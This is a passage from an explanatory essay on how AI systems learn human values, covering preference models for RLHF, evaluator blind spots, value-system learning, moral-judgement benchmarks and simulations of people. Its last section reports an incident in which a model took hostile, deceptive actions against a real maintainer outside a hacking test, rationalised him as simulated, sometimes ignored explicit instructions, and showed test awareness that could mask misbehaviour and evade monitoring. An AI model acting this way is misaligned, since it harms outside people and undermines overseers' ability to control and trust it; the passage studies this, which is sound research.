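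*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) studied these rules with a simple delivery game. A vehicle loses 1 point for each move, gains 1 for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. Suppose it starts ten moves from its destination. On path A, it makes three moves in the wrong direction and collects a coin, while on path B, it makes three moves towards the destination.

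| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Points on the path | −3 + 1 = −2 | −3 |
| Best possible final score afterwards | −2 − 13 + 50 = 35 | −3 − 7 + 50 = 40 |
| Regret, compared with the best score of 40 | 5 | 0 |
| Chance that people prefer this path, by total reward | 73% | 27% |
| Chance that people prefer this path, by regret | 1% | 99% |

If people judge by regret but the program assumes they judge by total reward, it will misread their answers and might infer, for example, that they dislike coins.

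Researchers usually respond by looking for a more realistic rule. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead tried to get people to follow the rule the program assumed. Because they taught everyone the game's scoring, they knew which reward function the program should recover. They compared each group with people who weren't prompted to follow the rule.

| What the researchers did | People per group | Shift towards total reward | Shift towards regret |
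|---|---|---|---|
| Showed each path's total reward or regret | 39 to 43 | Clear | Clear |
| Trained people to use the rule | 10 | Clear | Clear |
| Trained people in one game and tested them in another | 10 | Clear | None |
| Changed only the question | 9 | Small | Not statistically significant |

In the last experiment, the neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" One group saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and another saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The researchers suspect that calculating regret and then learning a new game tired people out. Also, people's untrained answers were already closer to regret, which left less room for a shift.

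Answers that fitted the rule better usually, but not always, led to a better reward function. People trained to judge by total reward in the original game followed the rule closely, but the program learned a worse reward function from their answers than from untrained people's. In a version with random tunnels, one question was designed to focus people on how a path turned out, but it significantly shifted their answers towards judging the decisions.

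These experiments show that a person's answer depends on the question, the training and what the person values, though most of the groups were very small. The approach works well when everyone knows what counts as a good result and only the method of comparison is in doubt. It is riskier when the aim is to discover people's values, because training people to apply a rule could teach them to leave out whatever the rule ignores. For language models, the choice of rule has mattered little so far because people usually compare single responses. It should matter more when they compare long tasks with many decisions.

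### What evaluators don't notice

A preference model can be correct and still mislead the AI if people are wrong about what they are judging. In a 2017 experiment, an AI was supposed to grasp a ball with a simulated robot hand. Some evaluators watching the video thought the hand was holding the ball when the hand was only in front of it, so they rewarded the wrong behaviour.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose that the AI connect feedback to what the evaluator believed had happened. Someone who praised the hand because they thought it was holding the ball has shown that they like grasping. In their mathematical model, a person scores something by its features:

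score = sum of (how strongly the person believes a feature is present × how much they like it)

In one of their examples, a child called Alice scores four stories, and the AI knows how strongly she thinks each feature is present:

| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear plot | Scariness | Moral lessons | Alice's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
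| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Subtracting story 2 twice from story 4 leaves one unit of non-linear plot and a score of 2, so Alice's weight for non-linear plots is 2. Story 2 then gives a weight of −1 for moral lessons, and the other stories give −2 for rule-breaking and 1 for scariness. Four scores are enough to predict her opinion of any story with these features.

The method fails if the evaluator never notices a feature. Lang and Forré imagine an evaluator who misses a security flaw in computer code. If none of the code seems flawed to the evaluator, the scores contain no information about flaws, so a reward function that favours flaws fits the scores as well as one that penalises them.

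An AI can correct for this if the evaluator notices even one flaw. Suppose the evaluator gives 2 to a working program without noticing its flaw, and −3 to another working program whose flaw they do notice. Given what the evaluator noticed, the AI can infer that a flaw lowers the score by 5 and change the first program's score to −3. An AI that ignored the evaluator's beliefs would be left with contradictory scores for two working, flawed programs.

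Lang and Forré prove that the AI can recover a person's preferences if the person's beliefs about the examples, taken together, cover every combination of features that can really occur. The person can make many mistakes, as long as they sometimes notice each important feature and the AI knows when they don't. But the AI needs a source for that knowledge, because praise for flawed code could mean that the person missed the flaw or that they like flaws. This is the problem of the planner and the reward function again, and a model of the person's beliefs resolves it by assuming how the person errs.

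An AI might not need an exact model of these beliefs. Lang and Forré show that a broader model is enough if it can represent everything the exact one can and still leaves no ambiguity. They suggest building one from a large AI model's internal features, and approximating the evaluator's view by telling the model to think like a typical human evaluator. They also suggest using an earlier, less capable version of the model, which might have blind spots similar to the evaluator's. They haven't tested these suggestions, and a weak AI model could easily miss different things than a person would.

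### Learning what a value means and how much it matters

A single reward function combines what people value with how much they value it. A group of researchers in Spain has tried to learn the two separately. Their programs start with the name of a value, such as "sustainability", and learn a "grounding", a way to measure how well an option serves that value. The programs then learn how much weight each person gives to each value.

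Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a driver who cares twice as much about efficiency as about sustainability:

| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | 2 × efficiency + sustainability |
|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Highway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

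The driver takes the highway, although the city route does better on the value they care about most. Weights like these are easier to inspect than a single learned reward function, and people can argue about them.

An earlier paper, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025), analysed real choices by 388 rail travellers in Switzerland, each of whom had chosen between two routes nine times. A single set of weights for three values (time, cost and comfort) matched 80.7% of the choices, and dividing the travellers into three groups, each with its own weights, matched 84.5%. Some of the improvement is automatic, since each traveller joins the group whose weights best fit their choices.

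About 262 travellers belonged to a group that cared mainly about comfort, 88 to one that cared mainly about time and 38 to one that cared mainly about cost. The program did not use the purpose of their trips, but trip purpose still differed between the groups. Business trips made up 23% of the time group and 9% of the whole sample, while shopping trips made up 16% of the cost group and 8% of the sample. This suggests that the groups reflect real differences between travellers, although these may be differences in circumstances more than in values. The same person might care about time on a business trip and cost on a shopping trip.

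The travellers never said which route was more comfortable. The researchers counted a route as more comfortable if it had fewer changes and more frequent trains. In the 28% of cases where these conflicted, the program could rate either route as more comfortable. With one set of weights for everybody, it gave comfort a weight of 99%. The researchers suggest that the program may have rated comfort in the conflicting cases to fit the travellers' choices. If so, "comfort" partly meant whatever travellers chose, much like the reward function that gives 1 to everything a person does.

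The 2026 study used simulated agents, so the researchers knew the true weights. In a road network based on Shanghai, the program predicted which of two routes an agent would prefer at least 95% of the time. But it sometimes got the weights wrong:

| | Sustainability | Comfort | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| True weights of one agent | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Learned weights | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.45 |

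Faster roads in this network also use less fuel, so an agent that cares only about speed and comfort behaves almost exactly like one that also cares about fuel. The mistake would matter if the roads changed. Suppose a new road saved one unit of time, used four more units of fuel and was equally comfortable. The agent would take it, for a gain of 0.67, but under the learned weights it would be a loss of 0.15, since 0.45 − (4 × 0.15) = −0.15.

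More varied roads could correct this kind of mistake, but not a wrong assumption about how people choose. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that everyone understands each value roughly the same way, adds their values together with fixed weights, and chooses rationally. The simulated agents did choose this way, but real people may treat some values as limits that no amount of convenience can outweigh, and may disagree about what a word like "fairness" means.

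### Values as feelings attached to concepts

These methods all treat values as something that ranks options. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, argues that a ranking isn't an adequate definition. In economics, a preference is just whatever determines a person's choice, and economists don't need to know what happens inside the person. Sotala thinks this leaves out several things that an AI would need to know:

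- **Conflict:** a drug addict may want the drug and also want to stop wanting it. In one test, children know that they will receive the treats on the tray they don't point to. Three-year-olds often point to the tray with more treats anyway, but presumably don't prefer to receive fewer.
- **Experience:** wanting something and liking it depend on different processes in the brain, and researchers can suppress one without affecting the other. Choices alone don't show whether the person liked what they chose.
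- **Change:** a list of current preferences doesn't show how a person's values might develop.
- **New cases:** American law traditionally held that landowners also owned the air above their land, without limit. After the invention of the aeroplane, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. Sotala suggests that the change cost landowners little and made a new kind of travel possible. An AI that knew only the old rule, and not the reasons for it, couldn't have worked this out.

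Sotala's alternative comes from reinforcement learning, where reward is what a system receives now and the value of a situation is the future reward the system can expect from it. A brain can't learn about every situation separately, so it forms concepts that group situations that have led to similar rewards. Sotala proposes that human values are concepts of this kind that people have come to care about for their own sake. The brain records how good or bad each concept is at least partly through "affect", the pleasant or unpleasant feeling that comes with it.

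Sotala argues that affect behaves as this theory would predict. It depends on the body's needs. For example, rats usually dislike very salty tastes but like them when they are short of salt. Affect also spreads to related things, so someone who was assaulted on a street may later feel afraid just thinking about walking there. Value spreads similarly in a reinforcement learning system, from one situation to those that lead to it.

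The definition doesn't avoid the theorem. Armstrong allows the observer to know a person's brain wiring as well as their actions, but the observer still can't deduce which parts of the brain represent what the person wants. Sotala supplies the normative assumption that feelings attached to concepts count as values. He also gives liking more importance than wanting, because wanting without liking resembles a compulsion, but he calls this a preliminary conjecture. Favoring liking is reasonable in cases of addiction, but it seems less suitable for someone who feels driven to finish writing a difficult book and doesn't enjoy the work.

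An AI that used this definition would need different data from what the methods described so far use. Besides knowing that someone took the doughnut, it would need to know how they felt about doughnuts, apples, health and self-control, when hungry and after eating, and whether they liked the doughnut or only wanted it. Psychologists have collected simple data of this kind. In one American survey, people's feelings about nuclear power helped predict whether they supported it, even after accounting for their general worldview.

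Covering a whole person would take far more data. Rating 1,000 concepts in ten states of mind, separately for wanting and liking, would take 20,000 answers, and the concepts would have to be the person's own rather than ones from a researcher's list. Self-reports may also be unreliable, as the experiment with swapped photographs showed, so the AI would probably also need physical measurements or brain recordings.

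Accurate data about feelings would still need interpretation. Sotala describes how someone who is afraid of snakes may start to avoid zoos, and then any situation where a friend might suggest visiting one. An AI could measure this fear perfectly and still not know whether the person would want help avoiding zoos or help overcoming the fear.

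## Have present-day models already learned what humans are and what they want?

Sotala's account of values would require thousands of answers from every person. Large language models have learned about people more easily. Companies train them on an enormous amount of text that people wrote, much of it about one another, and then on people's ratings of the models' answers. If asked whether Armstrong's smiling toy robot is a happy human, a current model will answer no, although nobody gave it a definition of "human". It is less clear how well this knowledge applies to unfamiliar cases, and whether it controls what a model does.

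### Learning from labelled moral judgements

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, an early large test of what language models know about morality. It has more than 130,000 examples about justice, duty, virtue, well-being and everyday right and wrong. Paid workers wrote most of the scenarios, often in pairs that differ by a few words. In one pair, Eric sees a man running for the lift and either holds the door or presses the button to close it. Other workers then labelled the scenarios again, and the researchers discarded those that people disagreed about. The researchers also took longer stories from an online forum where users vote on who was in the wrong, keeping only those with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement.

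The scores below are percentages, averaged over the five subjects. The researchers selected examples for the hard test to remove superficial clues. For justice, duty and virtue, a model got credit only if it answered a whole group of related questions correctly, which is why random guessing scores so low.

| Model | Ordinary test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 24.2 | 24.2 |
| GPT-3, shown a few examples | 39.3 | 32.3 |
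| ALBERT-xxlarge, trained on ETHICS | 71.0 | 47.9 |

These models are six years old, and their scores are now mainly of historical interest. A side experiment has aged better, because it shows what can happen when designers turn a model's judgements into a utility function. Hendrycks and colleagues trained models to give each scenario a number, U, using pairs of scenarios that people had ranked by how pleasant they would be:

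chance that scenario 1 is more pleasant than scenario 2 = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(U₂ − U₁))

RoBERTa-large learned to order 79.5% of the ordinary test pairs as people did. It scored winning $100,000 at 15.2, winning $101,000 at 14.9 and winning $101,101 at 11.5. Under the noisy rationality rule for two options, those scores imply only about a 2% chance that the largest prize was more pleasant than the smallest. The model scored a half-full cup at 0.2 and a half-empty cup at −1.7. It also rated the death of everyone on Earth above being in a severe car accident.

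A few such mistakes would be tolerable in a program that only sorted scenarios, but an AI that tried to maximize U would search for them, as an attacker searches for inputs that a classifier gets wrong. The models were also poor at identifying contested questions. Given one scenario that had divided the forum's users and one that hadn't, the best model was less certain about the divisive one only 69% of the time, when chance would give 50%.

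Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, trained a system called Delphi to predict people's moral judgements of everyday situations, using 1.7 million judgements, some of them from ETHICS. Delphi classified killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. Nobody could list every purpose that would excuse killing a bear, so this is the kind of case for which Hibbard wanted statistical learning.

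Delphi matched the human label on 92.8% of examples it had not seen, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) also compared it with GPT-4, which matched 79.5%. They concluded that general training doesn't fully teach a model to predict human moral judgement.

Two of their other results suggest that the models learned most of what they needed in general training. GPT-3 improved from 60.2% to 82.8% when its instructions included some examples, so much of its deficit came from lacking information about what kind of answer the labellers gave. Delphi reached 86.9% after training on 0.1% of the examples (fewer than 2,000), so its underlying language model evidently had much of the relevant knowledge already. Wentworth's hypothesis about shared concepts would predict something similar.

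The public quickly found Delphi's weaknesses. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi rated spending $15, $15,000 or $15 million on Christmas presents for your children as acceptable, and only $15 billion as unacceptable. Visitors also got it to produce racist and sexist verdicts, and its makers added a disclaimer within days. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* reports that Delphi had trouble with unlawful acts, such as running a red light because you are in a hurry.

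*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) argues that even a very accurate Delphi could only reproduce the answers that a poll of its labellers would give. This is a good reason not to treat Delphi as an authority on ethics, but it matters less for defining what people value, since Hibbard's stated goal was a system that classifies things as people do. The definition then depends on whose judgements are used, however, and Delphi's labellers were mostly educated white Americans. Jiang and colleagues accept that a crowd can share a prejudice, and propose correcting learned judgements with principles imposed from above. Those principles would be short written rules, which handle unusual cases poorly.

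*Discerning What Matters* (Snoswell and Lazar, 2025) compared the moral reasoning of six leading models with that of ordinary people and professional philosophers. The models generally reasoned better than the ordinary people about the usual short moral stories. The researchers then wrote new stories that scattered the morally important facts among irrelevant ones, and several models were significantly worse than people at picking out the important facts.

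*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) is more optimistic. It criticises earlier tests for relying on ad hoc collections of cases, and generates 1,000 stories by combining areas of social life with kinds of moral concern. When irrelevant details were added, all eight models changed how many morally relevant features they listed, but the overall assessment of their competence was still favourable. The two studies disagree about how well models notice what matters in a cluttered description, one of the skills Armstrong thinks they lack. Both ask a model for its judgement, but neither shows what the model would do with that judgement in the middle of another task.

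### Learning to predict what people do

Armstrong's 2015 proposal required a predictive model of people that could be taken out of one AI and put into another. The nearest thing to it so far is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, published in *Nature*. They collected data from 160 psychology experiments, in which more than 60,000 people made more than ten million choices, and rewrote it as a text dataset called Psych-101. They then further trained Llama 3.1, an open language model with 70 billion parameters, on this dataset.

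To test Centaur, they showed it the record of a participant it had not trained on, up to a certain point, and asked for the probability of each possible next choice. The score is a measure of surprise:

score = average of −ln(probability given to the choice the person actually made)

Lower scores are better. Centaur scored 0.44, which corresponds to giving the person's actual choice a typical probability of about 64%. The original Llama scored 0.58 (about 56%), and the specialised models psychologists had built for particular experiments scored 0.56 (about 57%). Centaur beat the specialised models in almost every experiment. It also predicted well when the researchers changed the story around a task from spaceships to magic carpets, when they added a third option to a two-option game, and when they tested it on a type of logical reasoning that Psych-101 didn't include.

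Critics have questioned how far Centaur is a model of people. Namazova and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, point out that Centaur sees a participant's real choices before it predicts the next one. If someone repeats their last choice 80% of the time, a program that sees that choice and always predicts a repeat will be right 80% of the time without representing anything about the task or the person's reasons. When Namazova and colleagues had Centaur play through whole experiments by itself, its behaviour diverged systematically from that of humans.

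In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) changed the instructions instead. In one test they replaced a task's description with an order to choose a particular option. A person would have obeyed, but Centaur continued to favour the answers that had been correct under the original instructions. This is another example of distribution shift, and a model that served as a definition of humans would have to withstand it.

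Psych-101 also consists mostly of small laboratory tasks, and its participants come largely from rich Western countries. It contains plenty of evidence about how people gamble, learn and remember, but very little about what kind of life they want. Even a perfect version of Centaur wouldn't solve Mindermann and Armstrong's problem, because predicting a choice doesn't reveal whether it was a mistake.

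Other researchers have tried to simulate particular people, which is closer to what Hibbard's design needs. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 Americans about their lives for two hours each. They gave a language model each transcript and asked it to answer a long social survey as that person would. The participants took the survey twice, two weeks apart, because people don't always give the same answers.

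The simulations matched about 69% of a person's answers, and people matched about 81% of their own earlier answers. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the study's main result of 85%. Simulations given only a person's age, sex, race and similar facts reached 71% on the same scale, so the interviews added a good deal. The simulations were less accurate about how people behaved in games played for money, where the corresponding figure was a correlation of 0.66.

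A model can match a high percentage of people's answers without predicting how individuals differ. If 80% of people answer "yes" to a question, a model that answers "yes" for everyone will be right 80% of the time but can't identify who would say "no". Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins*, used a stricter measure. They built simulations of people from their answers to hundreds of questions, ran 19 new studies on both the people and their simulations, and calculated how well differences between the simulations tracked differences between the people. The average correlation was only about 0.2, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is no relationship.

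For an AI that averages everyone's ratings, mistakes about individuals would matter less, as long as they cancelled out. The simulated ratings would be least accurate for people with unusual needs, because a simulation that lacks information about someone tends to assume they are typical. These checks also cover only existing surveys and games, not the unfamiliar futures that Hibbard's AI would ask about.

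### Do human-like representations make values easier to learn?

A system's internal picture of the world could also resemble a person's, even if the system hasn't been taught much about values. Researchers call this resemblance representational alignment. One way to measure it is to ask both people and a model how similar various things are, then compare their judgements.

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested whether human-like representations help a system learn values safely. Their learner repeatedly chooses from a set of actions described in text and, after each choice, receives a score based on people's judgements of that action. It estimates the scores of untried actions from those of similar ones, so its measure of similarity affects how many bad actions it tries while learning.

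An invented example shows why. A learner has found that returning a lost wallet scores 9 and that stealing a coat scores 1. It now considers keeping a lost wallet, and weights the two known scores by similarity:

| Measure of similarity | Weight on returning a wallet | Weight on stealing a coat | Estimated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| By meaning, as people judge it | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| By shared words | 0.8 | 0.2 | 7.4 |

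The second learner would try keeping the wallet and only then find out that people disapprove, while the first would avoid keeping it from the start. Wynn and colleagues found the same pattern with real judgements. Learners that judged similarity more as people do made fewer harmful choices while learning and generalised better to new actions. This held for morality and for ten values, including honesty and fairness, with similarity judgements taken from several language models.

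The result is encouraging for teaching a concept with few labels, because a learner with human-like representations starts with the right inductive bias. Its scope is narrow, though. The learner chose from a fixed list of ordinary actions, and its score was correct by construction, so it had no opportunity to deceive its judges or invent an action that only looked good. Human-like representations would be just as useful to an AI for predicting what people could be persuaded to accept.

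### Were the older claims about values wrong?

By 2023, the fluency of models such as GPT-4 had started an argument about the work of Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. Ben Garfinkel had raised a related doubt earlier. According to the summary in Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, machine learning already produces systems that recognise faces and fly helicopters, tasks that nobody can specify precisely, so it is odd to assume that it won't be able to learn human preferences.

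Matthew Barnett made the historical case in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. He opens with a warning that he does not accuse MIRI of thinking that AIs would fail to understand human values. His claim is about a middle step between understanding values and caring about them, which is for designers to obtain a usable function that separates good outcomes from bad ones. MIRI's writers treated this step as a hard, unsolved part of the problem. Barnett thinks GPT-4 comes close to solving it, because anyone can describe an outcome to it and get back a judgement about as sensible as an ordinary person's:

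U(w) = the language model's judgement of a description of outcome w

This is a compact definition in the sense that interested Christiano, because it takes one line to state and the trained model supplies the rest. Designers would still have to make an AI pursue U, but U would be simple to specify. Barnett doesn't claim that U captures everything humanity would want on ideal reflection, but he thinks people could survive the arrival of very powerful AI without a function that good.

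Yudkowsky replied that MIRI had always been concerned with getting values into an AI's preferences rather than into its predictions. Rob Bensinger, who also worked at MIRI, had expressed this view in the title of a 2013 essay, *The genie knows, but doesn't care*.

Several older texts support the critics. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom imagines an AI with the goal of making people happy that puts electrodes into the pleasure centres of their brains. He writes that the AI may well understand that its programmers didn't mean this, but its goal is to make people happy, not to do what the programmers meant. *The Value Learning Problem* (2016), by MIRI's Nate Soares, begins by observing that a machine intelligent enough to understand its designers' intentions would not necessarily act on them. In Yudkowsky's example of wired smiles, the AI also does something its designers didn't intend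 without misclassifying anything.

Other texts support Barnett. *Magical Categories* is mostly about how easily a system can learn the wrong concept from its labels. Soares's paper also discusses how a system could learn what to value from labelled data when the labels leave the concept ambiguous. Muehlhauser and Helm rejected learning from cases partly because the AI might pick up coincidental patterns. If motivation had been these writers' only concern, they would not have needed to say so much about learning the right concept.

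The older worry was also about timing. A superintelligence could work out what people value, but by then it might be too late to ask it, as Hibbard had conceded. A commenter on Barnett's essay thought this was what researchers had really changed their minds about. Around 2007, they expected that nobody could safely get human values into a convenient form before superintelligence arrived, but by 2023 a language model that posed no such danger had produced a fair approximation.

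Barnett is right about that change, and it removes one reason for despair in the early literature. The critics are right that most of that literature treated motivation as a separate problem, and that better judgements from a language model don't solve it. Much of the disagreement comes from the word "specify", which can mean writing down what is good or installing it as a goal.

U also has a weakness that both sides can accept. The language model judges a description of a future, and someone has to write that description. Like the modelled visitors to the pleasant town in Hibbard's design, the model might approve of a future because the description left out the altered brains. ARC's work on eliciting latent knowledge tries to solve the problem of getting an honest and complete description.

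A judge that is usually right may also not be a safe target to maximise. Yudkowsky once wrote that if someone began to alter an exact specification of worthwhile happiness, the value of what an AI produced would fall rapidly. RoBERTa-large's ratings show how this could happen, since the model was right about most pairs but rated the end of humanity as better than a car crash. Today's models wouldn't make that mistake, but nobody has shown that they would avoid comparable mistakes across all the outcomes a superintelligence could search. Armstrong's recent work on value generalisation assumes that they would make some.

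Opinions have not converged since 2023. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training an AI to behave well doesn't determine what it will end up wanting, however well it understands people. Anthropic's practice assumes the first half of Barnett's argument. Its constitution for Claude relies on the ordinary meanings of ethical words, which would be pointless if the model didn't already understand them. Whether the model then acts on that understanding has to be tested by experiment.

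### When a model's judgement and its actions disagree

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. AISI had left internet access on, and the usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. The model was supposed to attack only a simulated network, but in the most serious case it took hostile and deceptive action against a real public software project and its maintainer, neither connected to the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine runs out of 43 in which the model took actions outside the test that affected real people or organisations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

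During the test, Mythos 5 described the maintainer as a simulated character. If it really believed this, the incident resulted from poor understanding, and better information should have prevented it. At AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026).

During a long task, the model carries forward a summary of its earlier work. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information, each suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, or that the model was on the real internet. In one set of runs, the model continued its task from each edited summary, with a simulator in place of the internet. In the other, the researchers gave it the same summaries and asked it directly about the maintainer and about what the test allowed.

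The extra information changed the model's answers but not its behaviour. After about four additions, it answered more often than not that an attack would be out of bounds and would harm a real person. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in every run the researchers observed. When they added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. The sample is small, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%, but the rate should be close to zero for a model that reliably follows such an instruction.

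So Mythos 5 could make the correct judgement but didn't act on it. In many runs, its written reasoning never raised the possibility of harm, so we can't simply conclude that it knew it was harming someone and was indifferent. Across the models that Järviniemi and colleagues studied, explicit reasoning about harm appeared in between 11% and 57% of the runs in which a model attacked. The researchers suggest that training for good behaviour may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they couldn't check this because they had no access to the details of that training.

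They also found signs of what they call motivated reasoning. When they asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than any other model in the comparison. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers use such files too. The researchers had identified 15 kinds of invalid argument, and every one they observed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Incompetence alone should have produced some errors in the other direction, and it wouldn't explain why less capable Anthropic models made fewer invalid arguments.

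Mythos 5 had presumably learned as much about what a person is as any system of its time, but when a real person stood in the way of its task, it tended to classify that person as something else. Yudkowsky and Armstrong worried that an AI with a poor definition of a human would create strange objects that fit the definition. In this case the definition was fine, but the pressure of the task distorted how the model applied it to an ordinary person.

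In the replay of the incident, six of the seven models frequently attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all from Anthropic, showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 new simulated scenarios and ran eight models through them. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver an attack on an outside party, and the main reason it gave in its written reasoning for stopping short when it didn't. The models whose names begin with "GPT" are OpenAI's and the rest are Anthropic's.

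| Model | Attempted an attack | Main reason for stopping in other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
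| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same perfect record. But GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it saw no workable way to proceed, so it might behave worse if it were more skilled or the target were easier. Identical behaviour can come from very different aims, as one would expect from Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem. The models' written reasoning helps to tell these aims apart, if it accurately records why each model stopped.

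Anthropic's models newer than Mythos 5 did much better, but they were also much more likely to suspect that their conduct was being tested. Mythos 5 mentioned this possibility in 2% of its runs and, when asked afterwards what the exercise was for, identified it as a test of alignment 45% of the time. The newer models did both more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't say how much of the improvement came from better values and how much from better recognition of tests. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results from its tools were fabricated, so it might act differently on the real internet.

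The trend has continued in later models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects figures from Anthropic's audits, which look for internal signs that a model is treating a situation as a test and that this has affected a choice. Such signs appeared in 32% of transcripts for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for the more recent Mythos 5.2. cheema complains that Anthropic doesn't estimate how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, a good result on a test of conduct is hard to interpret.

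A designer might hope to avoid these problems as Barnett proposes, by treating the model's answers to direct questions as the definition and using them to control its actions. The replay gives this idea some support, since the model's answers were much better than its actions. But the answers became reliable only after the researchers had added several facts. With the original summary, which reflected the model's own mistaken account of events, Mythos 5 often answered that the maintainer was simulated. Anthropic had the same difficulty in an earlier incident of its own, where its monitoring system would probably not have flagged what Mythos 5 did because the model's reasoning contained a justification for it.
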